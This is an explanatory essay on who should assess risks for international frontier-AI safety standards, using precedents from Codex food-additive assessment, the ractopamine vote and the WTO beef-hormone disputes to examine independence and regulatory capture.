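# Who assesses the risks behind international safety standards for frontier AI

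## Risk assessment, standards and the meaning of independence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them, which can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. International safety standards for frontier AI are written rules, thresholds and methods that several countries, or standards bodies with members in many countries, agree on. If countries agree that a dangerous model must meet a standard before its developer releases it, somebody has to assess how dangerous a given model is. That assessor could be an international panel of scientists, a government institute, a committee inside a standards organisation, a body that the developers set up and fund, or a private testing firm. These assessors answer to different people and see different evidence, so the choice between them can decide what the standard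 requires in practice.

Regulators of food, chemicals and medicines met the same problem decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm under stated conditions of exposure or use. *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short public guide from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains that a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. The hazard stays the same, but the risk changes with the swimmer's distance from the shark, the time spent in the water and the presence of a cage.

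An AI model that can write working attack software is a hazard in this sense. The risk it poses depends on who can use it, what safeguards the developer has added and how well the likely targets defend themselves. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly do not assess that risk. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that these thresholds serve as proxies for risk but do not express likelihood or severity, and that they often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape.

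Older industries put numbers on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI has few comparable figures, because the modelling that would link a test result to actual harm is still at an early stage. Assessors can therefore learn a good deal about the hazard but must still infer most of the risk.

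### Separating assessment from management

In the 1970s American regulators fought bitter public disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Congress asked for a study of whether to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules. The resulting report, the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), divided regulation into two activities. Risk assessment is the scientific work of identifying hazards and estimating the risk they pose. Risk management is deciding how much risk to accept and what to require, taking into account costs, politics and engineering as well as the science.

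The 1983 study broke assessment into four steps. An assessor asks whether a substance causes a given harm, how the probability of harm rises with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in, then combines the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainties. In a rough counterpart for AI, an assessor would ask whether a model can help with, say, a cyberattack, how much more damage an attacker does with that help, and how many people with the motive can get that help.

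The committee wanted regulators to keep the two activities distinct in their reasoning and documents, but it did not want a separate organisation to do the assessing. Its main reason was that the trouble with risk assessment was sparse and uncertain data, and moving the assessors to a separate organisation would not produce more data. It had also compared agencies with different degrees of separation and found no clear advantage in any one structure, and it expected a separate body to respond more slowly to what regulators needed. It asked instead for written assessments that state the grounds for each choice, and for independent scientific review of major assessments.

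International food regulation separates risk assessment from risk management more firmly. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* call for a "functional separation" of the two, to protect the integrity of the science and reduce conflicts of interest. The Commission, in which governments agree on food standards, manages the risk, and expert bodies convened by the UN's food and health agencies (the FAO and the WHO) assess it. But the principles also describe interaction between assessors and managers as essential.

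A long-standing objection to all this is that the science already involves value judgments. Someone has to choose the question, decide which evidence counts and set the safety margin, and each choice can change the result. The National Research Council acknowledged in 1983 that when data are missing, an assessor has to choose among several defensible ways of bridging the gap, and that this choice may involve policy as well as science.

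One of its examples was the step from high doses to low ones, and invented numbers show how much the choice of model can change the estimate. Suppose 10 percent of test animals develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and people take in 0.1 units. A straight line drawn from that result down to zero predicts tumours in 0.01 percent of people, or 5,000 cases in a population of 50 million. A model that assumes no effect below 1 unit predicts none. Without data on low doses, nobody can tell which model is right, and an assessor who picks the straight line has made a cautious choice on the public's behalf.

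In frontier AI, the corresponding choice is often the baseline, which settles much of the result before anyone runs a test. Many developers report marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some reference point. Ziosi and colleagues found that the reference point varies among human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack starts at 1 percent and each new generation of models adds half a percentage point. After six generations the chance is 4 percent, but every developer could have truthfully reported that its model added only half a point to the risk from models already on the market.

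Codex partly addresses the role of values in risk assessment. Under its principles, risk managers should set a "risk assessment policy" in advance, in consultation with the assessors and other interested parties, so that the main judgement calls are written down before the results are known. The assessment still depends on value judgements, but they are made by people who answer to governments, and outsiders can see them. This seems a reasonable defence of separating risk assessment from risk management, provided that the managers write the policy first. It also means that the assessor never fully controls the question, which matters for any claim to independence.

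### Which AI standards need a risk assessment

A standard is an agreed written rule, threshold or method. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, which happens when, for instance, legislators refer to it in a regulation. People use the word for quite different documents. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, sorts AI standards by purpose, and four groups come out of it:

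- terminology standards, which fix what words mean;
- process and management standards, which lay down what an organisation should do, such as how it manages risk or responds to an incident;
- measurement and testing standards, which lay down how to test a model and, in some cases, what result is good enough;
- interface standards, which let systems from different makers work together.

A safety threshold in a testing standard needs a risk assessment to show that models below the line are safe enough and that models above it are not. The choice of test also needs one if the test is supposed to track a real harm. Process standards require an organisation to assess its own risks, so they tend to leave the judgement with that organisation, which for frontier AI is usually the developer. Terminology and interface standards mostly do not need a risk assessment, except for definitions that decide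 which models a rule covers, because these can contain an unstated judgement about danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game such definitions to lighten their regulatory burden.

When Fort surveyed the field in 2024, standards bodies had put most of their effort into terminology and were starting to work on process. Testing standards, where the identity of the assessor matters most, still needed much work.

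### Five tests of independence

Almost every assessor claims to be independent, and the word covers arrangements that have little in common. Five questions make the claim easier to check:

1. Who appoints the assessor? A party that can choose its examiner can choose a lenient one, or decline to reappoint a strict one.
2. Who pays? This includes the individual experts' other income as well as the organisation's budget.
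3. Who supplies the data and the access? An assessor can only judge what it sees.
4. Who frames the question? The scope, the baseline and the deadline all belong here.
5. Who controls publication? A finding that the assessed company can suppress protects nobody outside it.

Some AI audits have done badly on nearly all of these questions. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits that were called "external" even though the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. Tests of frontier models also tend to depend on privileged access, which the developer grants. Under the proposed remedies, regulators could keep a list of auditors and rotate them, pooled or public money could replace the developer's fee, and the law could give auditors a right to publish critical findings.

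More often, an assessor passes some tests and fails others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had full discretion over the content of *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments nominated members of an advisory panel and companies sent comments, but the writers decided what to print, so they clearly pass the test on publication. For data, however, they relied on existing research, some of it from the companies under discussion, and they had no power to demand what those companies had kept back. For example, the finding that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations draws on the AI companies' own security analyses.

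A finding can be right even if the assessor fails a test of independence, and a company-funded study can be excellent. The failure shows where pressure could affect the assessment, and so what a sceptical reader ought to check. It also matters whom the assessor is independent of. The Codex principles require experts to be independent "with regard to the interests involved", and a government that hopes its own AI industry will prosper has an interest too.

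### How capture happens without corruption

A regulator or standard-setter is captured when it steadily comes to favour the interests of those it regulates. In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, the legal scholar Ayelet Berman argues that capture in standard-setting usually happens legally, without the bribes and promises of future jobs that the word suggests. It arises at what Berman calls the "input" stage, while the body is gathering the information and opinions on which it will decide.

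As products grow more complex, regulators rely more on what companies tell them, and the standards drift towards what the companies prefer. This is called information capture. It can happen even when a company answers every question accurately, because the company still chooses which studies to run and which results to volunteer.

Representational capture arises from who takes part in a body's work. A body that hears mainly from industry will probably come to see matters as industry does, even if participation is formally open to all. At Codex, industry associations and consumer groups may attend as observers, but Berman reports that the industry associations vastly outnumber the others. This imbalance can hurt rival companies as well as the public, because the companies taking part can push for requirements that are cheap for them and expensive for absent competitors. Poorer countries may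 then adopt a standard written without them in mind.

Of the five tests, information capture shows up under data and access, and representational capture under appointment and framing. An assessor with public funding and freedom to publish can still suffer from information capture, so money alone is a poor guide to independence. Personal income can also matter. During the swine flu pandemic, critics accused the WHO of relying on scientists whose funders included drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance, and of failing to publish the conflict. The alleged weakness lay with the individual experts, even though the WHO itself was a public body.

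National law often restrains this sort of influence, though imperfectly. International bodies largely escape such law, and Berman regards that as the main danger in moving standard-setting to the international level. The essay's examples come mostly from health policy, and some, including the swine flu case, rest on accusations. The essay gives good reason to expect capture where information and representation are uneven, but it doesn't measure the problem or offer a way to tell how far capture has shifted a particular standard.

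### What it costs to leave the companies out

Regulated companies often have the best data and many of the people who understand it, which makes it difficult to address one-sided information by keeping them out of the assessment. Berman treats this knowledge as a real benefit of industry involvement, noting that regulators first turned to companies because they could not keep up with fast-changing products on their own.

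This point applies especially to frontier AI. A developer can inspect a model's internal workings and training data, and see how customers use the model after release. An outsider who can only type in questions and read the answers sees much less, and Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this kind of testing misses risks that deeper access would reveal. Rigorous testing also takes specialist staff and a lot of computing power, which only a handful of organisations have. An assessor with no ties to any developer could pass four of the five tests and still produce a worse estimate than the developer's own safety team. The 1983 committee's argument about sparse data applies here almost unchanged. That committee itself included interested parties, with one member from the chemical company American Cyanamid and another from the United Auto Workers union, alongside academics and consultants.

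Companies can supply evidence without judging it. In the European Union, a company applying for approval of a food ingredient may provide the data, according to *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?*, an explainer from the European Food Information Council (EUFIC). A scientific panel evaluates the data and can ask for more, from industry or other sources, and a separate risk manager makes the decision. The applicant still has influence over the data, but it has no seat on either body.

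A company that needs an authority's approval has a reason to answer its requests for further data. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most AI risk management initiatives were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Where no law applies, an AI developer can decline an assessor's request.

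## Food additives and residues: expert committees and the Codex Alimentarius

The scientists who assess food chemicals for international standards have no legal power over companies either. Companies send them studies anyway, because a new additive cannot enter the main international standard until these scientists have found it safe, and a product with no international limit is harder to export. An assessor without legal powers can still get data if something valuable depends on its verdict.

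The Codex Alimentarius (Latin for "food code") is a collection of international food standards. Governments adopt them in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which first met in 1963. As of July 2026, the FAO counts 188 countries and the European Union as members. Two of the expert bodies that advise the Commission matter most here. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives, contaminants and veterinary drug residues, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) covers pesticides. FAO's *Scientific advice*, an official overview, dates JECFA to 1956 and JMPR to 1963, so JECFA is older than the Commission.

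### From a request to a limit

If a company wanted to sell a new sweetener worldwide, a government would first propose it to the Codex Committee on Food Additives, where national delegates keep a priority list of substances for JECFA to review. The delegates revised that list at their 2026 meeting, as National Law Review's *Codex Alimentarius* reports, and the full Commission approved the revision in July. Pesticides follow a parallel route. In July 2025, the Codex secretariat asked for comments on the list of pesticides awaiting review by JMPR.

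The FAO and the WHO then publish a call for data. The maker sends in a file on how it produces the sweetener, what happened to animals that ate it, and how much food companies would use. Anyone with relevant studies can submit them, but for a new product the maker usually has most of the existing studies.

JECFA members invited by the FAO write specifications for an additive's identity and purity, while those invited by the WHO concentrate on its toxicology. Wearne explains in *From Development to Regulatory Approval and International Safety Review* that the specifications help ensure the additive on sale is equivalent to the material tested for safety. Wearne chaired the Commission from 2021 to 2024 and writes as a supporter of the system. An AI standard would need some counterpart to these specifications, since developers often keep changing a model after testing it.

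If the evidence is good enough, JECFA sets a safe daily intake for the sweetener. Only additives with such a figure, or that JECFA has otherwise found safe, can go into the Codex general standard for additives. The additives committee then works out a maximum level for each type of food and checks that the additive serves a useful purpose there. Finally, the governments in the Commission adopt the levels. Codex standards are voluntary, but they carry weight under trade law.

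For pesticides, the experts also look at trials that measure how much residue remains on a crop when farmers use the product as directed. The limit is based on that amount, provided that people's total intake stays within the safe level. A shipment above the limit is therefore more often a sign of misuse than of danger. WHO's *Pesticide residues in food*, the report of JMPR's 2025 meeting, contains reviews of 38 pesticides.

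Codex reported in 2018 that a standard took 4.2 years on average, though pesticide limits and additive levels took much less. Developers would release and replace several generations of frontier AI models in four years.

### The acceptable daily intake

JECFA sets a safe level called the acceptable daily intake (ADI). *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) uses the definition in JECFA's glossary, which describes the ADI as an estimate of how much of a substance a person can take in every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk. The unit is milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

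Suppose researchers feed the sweetener to rats at several doses, and the highest dose with no harmful effect is 100 mg per kg of body weight a day. JECFA divides that dose by a safety factor, usually 100. This combines a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats with another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others.

- 100 mg per kg ÷ 100 = 1 mg per kg of body weight a day
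- 1 mg per kg × 60 kg = 60 mg a day for a 60 kg adult

The experts then compare the ADI with what people are likely to consume. Say food companies want to use 60 mg of the additive per litre in soft drinks and 100 mg per kg in biscuits. An adult who has half a litre of the drink and 100 g of biscuits takes in 30 mg plus 10 mg, which is two thirds of the ADI. For a 20 kg child the ADI is 20 mg, which the drink alone would exceed. If the additives committee cut the level in drinks to 20 mg per litre, the same drink and biscuits would give the child exactly 20 mg. Committee members can also screen a proposed level against the most a person could physically eat and drink in a day.

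The safety factor of 100 is a convention rather than a measured value, and "appreciable" has no numerical definition either. A factor of 200 would halve the adult's limit to 30 mg a day on the same evidence. But the convention helps the assessors because it was in place before the sweetener's maker applied, so neither the maker nor a hostile government can easily bargain over it for one product. Experts still use some judgement, varying the factor when the data are unusually strong or weak.

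The method also works only if some dose has no effect, so JECFA does not set an ADI for substances that may do harm at any dose, such as some that damage DNA. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent might be a level of capability at which models in wide use have done no serious harm, with a margin below it. But there is no agreed unit for measuring that margin.

### Who the experts are

Both committees do well on the first of the five tests, appointment. For JECFA, the WHO keeps a roster of toxicologists and epidemiologists, which currently runs from 2026 to 2030. Scientists applied for a place or already belonged to the WHO's expert panel on food safety, and WHO staff reviewed the applications with an external referee. The WHO then chooses people from the roster for each meeting according to the substances on the agenda. FAO's *Call for submission of applications to establish a roster of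 experts* describes a similar arrangement for JMPR, with members from governments and universities who sit on an FAO panel or in a WHO assessment group. Companies have no part in choosing the members of either committee, who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent an employer or a country.

Before a JECFA meeting, the WHO asks the experts it has selected to declare any interests connected with the substances under review. A toxicologist who once advised a sweetener company might therefore have a conflict over sweeteners but not over arsenic. The WHO's general rule is that members of its advisory groups must be free of "any real, potential or apparent conflicts of interest", as it stated in a call for advisers on pesticide specifications, who form a separate group from JMPR. When WHO officials find a conflict, they can exclude the expert from the whole meeting, exclude the expert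 only from the discussion of the substance concerned, or disclose the interest and let the expert take part. Because the officials decide, outsiders have to trust their judgement of how serious a conflict is.

Rules of this kind mostly target commercial ties, but experts can also have ties to governments. Drawing experts from governments protects the committee less from government influence than from company influence. For example, an official whose own agency has already approved a pesticide may find it awkward to reach a different view of it at JMPR.

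The working principles of the Codex Alimentarius Commission separate risk assessors from risk managers. The Commission's *Draft Risk Analysis Principles* for the committee that then handled additives and contaminants required the committee to base its recommendations on JECFA's assessment. If the delegates needed more scientific guidance, they could send JECFA a more specific request. The Commission also accepts that it should not go ahead with a standard when there is evidence of a risk to health but the data are insufficient.

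Governments still decide which substances JECFA takes up first and what they want to know about them. The experts have more control over publication, and a company cannot block a finding it dislikes. According to the trade journal Quality Assurance Magazine, JECFA's conclusions appear in a WHO series that anyone can read online, along with detailed monographs on the evidence behind them.

### Studies from the companies

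The weak point of JECFA and JMPR is their data. They have no laboratories of their own, and most of the toxicology for a new additive or pesticide comes from the company that wants it approved. Much of it is in unpublished company reports, which outsiders know only through the experts' summaries. Berman calls this information capture, although in food the dependence on companies is at least open and familiar.

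Makers could pay for safety tests without choosing the laboratory or designing the study, because a public body could charge them a fee and commission the tests itself. The usual defence of letting makers run the tests is that they ought to pay, which is a good argument only about who should bear the cost. Long animal studies are expensive, and the maker expects to profit from the product. If public agencies paid for the studies, taxpayers would be subsidising private products, and the money might come out of research on contaminants such as arsenic, which no company has a commercial reason to fund.

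Food regulators rely on two main safeguards. The first is good laboratory practice, a set of rules on study quality that requires a laboratory to write its plan in advance, keep the raw data and admit inspectors. These rules make fraud and carelessness riskier, but they do not ensure that the study addresses the right question. A flawless 90-day study cannot detect a harm that takes two years to appear. The second safeguard is an open call for all relevant data, which lets rival companies, academics and governments submit studies that the maker would rather leave out. But the call cannot supply a study that nobody ran, and the secretariat has no sure way to learn of an unfavourable one that a company kept to itself. AI rules that set a quality standard for evaluations but let developers choose which ones to run would also fail to ensure that the right questions are studied.

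Governments sometimes supply some of the evidence. When JECFA reviewed the veterinary drug ractopamine in 2010, it used data from China, according to the trade news site eFeedLink (2012). China was one of the importing countries that exporters hoped would accept meat from treated animals, so the evidence did not come only from parties that wanted a favorable finding.

### The ractopamine vote

Farmers add ractopamine to feed to make pigs and cattle put on more lean meat. The US Food and Drug Administration found the drug safe for use in pigs in 1999. By 2012, the agency and 26 other national authorities accepted the drug or its residues, but the European Union and China did not. JECFA assessed ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended residue limits.

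The limits were low, at 10 micrograms per kg in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney (3tres3, *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*). Someone who ate 300 g of pork with residues at the muscle limit would take in 3 micrograms of the drug.

Codex adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus, but its members could not agree on limits for ractopamine, and in 2011 the Commission again failed to adopt them. US trade and agriculture officials, commenting for the Office of the US Trade Representative, were "extremely disappointed" and complained that political considerations had interfered with science. Members also argued over procedure. Alemanno and Capodieci record a ballot in which 59 members supported a secret vote on the limits and 68 opposed it.

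In July 2012 the Commission voted on the limits themselves. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports 69 votes in favour, 67 against and seven abstentions. If one member in favour had voted against, the result would have been a tie. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014) allows the European Union to cast as many votes as it has member states present and entitled to vote, or the states to vote for themselves. The EU had 27 member states at the time, so it could have accounted for up to 27 of the 67 votes against.

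Such votes are rare. In All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012), the president of the American Feed Industry Association said this was only the third in Codex's 49 years. The Commission had also voted narrowly in 1995, when it adopted limits for growth hormones in beef. The association welcomed the 2012 result as a victory for science, and the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) similarly lists the vote among actions that affirmed the importance of science. The Council of the European Union (2012), where the member states' ministers meet, regretted that a majority of two had decided the matter and called consensus a fundamental principle of Codex.

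The dispute was partly scientific. EFSA, the European Union's food safety assessor, had reviewed ractopamine in 2009 and judged the human data too weak to support an ADI, while JECFA had looked at much the same evidence and thought it sufficient. Some other objections fell outside JECFA's assessment of whether the residues are safe to eat. For instance, researchers had studied whether the drug makes pigs more aggressive, which is a question of animal welfare.

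Both sides also had money at stake. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the vote a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge import bans. In August 2012 Taiwan's government announced plans to allow ractopamine residues in imported beef, with labels showing the meat's origin.

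Separating the scientists from the decision seems to have protected their work. Governments that disliked JECFA's conclusion could vote against the standard, but they could not rewrite the assessment, and anyone could compare it with EFSA's. The separation did much less to get the standard accepted, and many governments continued to reject it. If an AI standard decided whose models could enter which markets, many governments would probably reject it even if they respected the assessor, at least when they expected the result to help or hurt their own companies.

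### Industry among the delegates

Companies have no seat on JECFA or JMPR, but they are well represented in the Codex meetings where governments decide. Many attend through associations with observer status. The FAO counted 246 observer organisations in July 2026. The Codex secretariat and lawyers from the FAO and the WHO examine applications, and a committee of member governments then makes a recommendation to the heads of the two agencies. Observers receive the working papers, submit written views and speak when the chair invites them, but they cannot vote.

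Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* answers by citing the rule that observers contribute expertise while delegations nominated by governments take the final decisions. This is accurate but incomplete, because governments can also include industry representatives in their delegations. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, for example, allows interested industry and consumer groups to join as advisers and sit with the official delegates at their own expense, which trade associations can usually afford more easily than consumer groups.

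Berman reported that industry associations far outnumber other observers, and researchers have since measured this. When Codex had 219 observer organisations, around 75 percent of the non-governmental ones represented industry. One team examined the labelling committee's documents from 2016 to 2023, when delegates were drafting guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels. Industry made up 84.2 percent of the observers and 16.1 percent of the people in government delegations. Ministries other than health supplied another 59.8 percent of the delegation members, and 47.9 percent of the country representation came from high-income countries. Another team studied a review of baby food rules in Codex's nutrition committee and found that 81 percent of the delegations that attended most regularly included somebody from the private sector. Business associations made up about 60 percent of the observers.

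These figures measure presence, not influence, which is harder to count. They also come from work on labels and infant nutrition, where marketing matters as much as toxicology, so they are little direct evidence about the committees on additives and residues. Even so, they point to a limit of the Codex model. Its working principles separate the assessors from the managers but don't keep companies apart from either group. A manufacturer can supply most of the studies that JECFA reads and then sit with a government delegation when the additives committee discusses the result.

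### Money, workload and the American withdrawal

The expert committees look financially independent of industry. The FAO and the WHO each finance their own part of the scientific advice, and national governments add voluntary contributions. Manufacturers pay for their own studies but not for the people who evaluate those studies. The Codex committees are funded separately, largely by the governments that chair them.

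This leaves the assessors dependent on a fairly small number of donors. In a briefing covered by Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025), JECFA's secretariat said that the WHO's support for the committee came mainly from voluntary government donations, which had fallen significantly while requests for evaluations were rising. JECFA held a meeting on additives in June 2025, but it cut its October meeting to a single substance, arsenic, deferred a planned evaluation of dioxins and postponed a meeting on veterinary drugs. The secretariat warned that it might have to assess fewer additives and hold shorter or less frequent meetings in future.

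The cuts affected both contaminants, which have no commercial sponsor, and drugs, which do, so there is no sign that the agencies favoured paying interests. But a deferral can matter as much as a finding, because without an assessment the delegates have no basis for a new limit. The queue has kept growing. In July 2026 the Commission approved new priority lists of veterinary drugs and additives for JECFA, according to Keller and Heckman's *Codex Alimentarius*, a law firm's account of the session.

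The US withdrawal from the WHO probably explains some of JECFA's shortfall, but other governments were also reducing their aid, and nobody has shown how much the withdrawal contributed. President Trump gave a year's notice in January 2025, and when it ran out the United States owed about $260 million in unpaid dues, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). The WHO had by then cut 1,241 posts. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that the United States had provided nearly a fifth of the agency's budget and that its departure led to a cut of about 20 percent in the 2026–27 budget. China has promised the WHO an additional $500 million by 2030, which would help with the shortfall but make the agency more dependent on another large donor. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who heads the WHO, wants membership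 fees to eventually cover half the budget so that the agency is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors".

The FAO's budget is under pressure too. A paper for the FAO's finance committee (2025) describes falling voluntary contributions on top of 14 years of erosion in the regular budget. The agency found an extra $500,000 for the Codex secretariat in 2026–27 to fund reactivated committees, publishing and computer systems, but it announced no matching increase for the expert bodies.

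The United States is still in Codex. The Commission is open to members of either parent agency, so a country that leaves the WHO can remain through the FAO. In June 2026 the U.S. Codex Office's *Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2026) invited the public to comment on draft American positions for the July session. At that session, the United States became a co-chair of a working group on new foods. It can still vote on limits based on JECFA's work, although it has stopped paying dues to one of the two agencies that run JECFA.

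## Beef hormones at the WTO: how trade law gives an assessment force

Governments fight over Codex limits largely because of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995. Its members agree on rules for trade and can bring complaints when another member breaks them. A panel, usually of three people, hears each complaint, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing tribunal called the Appellate Body. If the loser keeps its law unchanged, the winner may put extra tariffs on the loser's exports. Codex cannot enforce its standards this way, but a WTO treaty refers to them, and so indirectly to the JECFA assessments behind them.

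### How a voluntary standard becomes a benchmark

The treaty is the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. For food safety, its definition of international standards names Codex.

Suppose Codex allows 20 mg of a sweetener per litre of soft drink. If a country sets the same limit, WTO panels will presume that its rule is necessary for health and lawful unless a complainant shows otherwise. A country may seek more protection with a 5 mg limit, but Article 5.1 requires it to base that limit on a risk assessment. If JECFA's evaluation supports only the 20 mg limit, that country needs another assessment.

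Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when there is too little science for a proper assessment. The government must then seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Many restrictions on frontier AI would need a similar provision because so much of the evidence is missing.

Codex limits remain voluntary, but a government that wants to depart from them has to justify doing so, and members soon recognized the consequences. At a later session, the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted a set of broad guidelines by 46 votes to 16. The United States then objected that it was "highly inappropriate" to adopt such guidelines before countries had considered their legal impact in light of the WTO agreements. Chile, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates supported the objection.

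### Five hormones and a secret ballot

Some cattle farmers give their animals hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, restricted the practice in 1981 and banned it in 1988, for both European and imported meat. It still allowed some uses for veterinary treatment. The later dispute concerned six hormones: three that occur naturally (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three that are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA).

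By 1988 JECFA had evaluated all of these except MGA and judged them safe for growth promotion if farmers followed good practice. Residue limits for those five hormones came before the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1995. European governments wanted to wait for a scientific conference that the EC was organising for later that year, but members rejected an adjournment by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot on the limits, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

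The EC's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the Codex Commission's decision to be more transparent, and warned that the EC might rethink its participation in Codex. Several European governments distanced themselves from the warning, and Britain dissociated itself from the whole statement.

At the same session, delegates voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Those limits were still awaiting adoption in 2012, according to the USDA. A few votes decided which substances got an international benchmark. The narrow margin made no difference under trade law, because the SPS Agreement's definition of a Codex standard does not require consensus.

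### The first ruling

The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996 and won before a panel the next year. The panel found that the EC had no risk assessment to support its ban, had departed from Codex standards without justification, and had treated similar risks differently in a way that restricted trade. The Appellate Body's 1998 decision, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, upheld the result but changed much of the reasoning.

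The panel had read the duty to base national rules on international standards as a duty to conform to them. The appeal judges rejected this reading because it would have made recommendations binding without any sign that governments had agreed to that. They described a country's choice of a higher level of protection as a right in itself, not an exception it must specially justify. A complainant must still make an initial case that the stricter measure breaks the treaty.

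The judges also held that a country may rely on a risk assessment by another WTO member or an international organisation instead of carrying out its own. This matters for countries that cannot afford their own scientists, and it would matter even more for AI, because few governments can test a frontier model. A small country could restrict a model based on another government's assessment if that assessment reasonably supported the restriction.

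The assessment also doesn't have to reflect the majority of scientific opinion. The judges accepted that a responsible government may sometimes act on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists, especially when the risk is to life. This gives governments more room for caution than they would have if JECFA's answer were final.

The EC lost anyway, because its evidence did not support its ban. Several of the scientific reports it cited, including JECFA's, had concluded that the hormones were safe when farmers used them properly. It also cited work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, which showed a general cancer risk from hormones. That was evidence of a hazard, but the treaty required an assessment of the particular risk from residues in meat from treated cattle, and IARC had not assessed those residues.

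One scientist advising the panel, Dr Lucier, did estimate that risk. He said that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. The judges observed that this could mean up to 371 cancers in an EC population of 371 million. The estimate was only for women, so about half that number would be more accurate. The judges decided that the opinion of one scientist who had not himself studied residues in meat did not outweigh the studies that had found the meat safe.

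The EC had also argued that farmers might misuse the drugs and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel had excluded this argument because it concerned risk management, but the judges pointed out that the SPS Agreement never uses that term. They said an assessment could consider risk "in human societies as they actually exist", including misuse and weak enforcement. But the EC had not studied how often misuse happened or how much harm it would do. A similar rule for AI would let assessors consider criminals and careless users, but would require evidence about such people.

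The result for MGA is more troubling. Codex had no limit for this hormone, and the United States and Canada declined to submit any assessments of it, saying the material was proprietary and confidential. The EC had almost no evidence of its own, so its ban on MGA failed too. Article 5.7 might have helped, but the EC had not presented its ban as provisional. A country that restricted a foreign AI model could face the same problem if the developer kept its test results secret. A trade rule that requires an assessment should also require those who hold the data to disclose it, or at least count their refusal against them.

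### Scientists judging a challenge to their own work

The EC kept its ban after the ruling. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. An EC scientific committee published a new assessment the same year and reviewed it in 2000 and 2002, drawing on 17 studies. In 2003 the EC replaced its old rules with a permanent ban on oestradiol and a provisional one on the other five hormones.

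The EC said this put it in compliance. The American trade office, the USTR, thought the EC had merely "re-packaged" the old ban, so it kept the tariffs in place. The EC then brought a case of its own, and a new panel had to weigh the European assessment against JECFA's. The EC argued that JECFA had used outdated data, noting that nearly all the studies behind the committee's 2000 report on MGA dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

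Two of the scientists the panel chose as advisers, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had worked on those JECFA evaluations. Boisseau was a member of JECFA from 1987 to 2002 and chaired its 1999 session, which set acceptable daily intakes for the three natural hormones. Boobis was a joint rapporteur at that session and again in 2000, when JECFA assessed MGA. The panel knew this and considered it an advantage, because the two men could explain JECFA's work. It also asked them whether the EC's assessment showed that the meat could be harmful. They said it did not, and the panel relied on their answers.

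The Appellate Body ruled this improper in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008). It agreed that both men were highly qualified and did not accuse them of dishonesty, but reasoned that people in their position have a "natural inclination" to defend the approach they helped to develop. Some of Boisseau's answers did judge the EC's conclusions against JECFA's. The panel should have asked whether the European science could support the EC's conclusions, and a comparison with JECFA's work doesn't settle that.

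Canada replied that JECFA decides by consensus, so its reports do not belong to any one member. The judges answered that participants still tend to identify with a result they agreed to, particularly if they chaired the meeting or helped draft the report. Canada also warned that excluding participants would shrink the pool of experts and make it hard to find advisers on every question.

That second objection would be stronger for frontier AI, where few people outside the developers have tested the most capable models. But a tribunal could still draw on the original assessors' knowledge by having them explain as witnesses what they did and why, while other scientists judged the challenge. The Appellate Body did not prescribe this arrangement, though part of its criticism was that the panel's questions had gone well beyond JECFA's own work.

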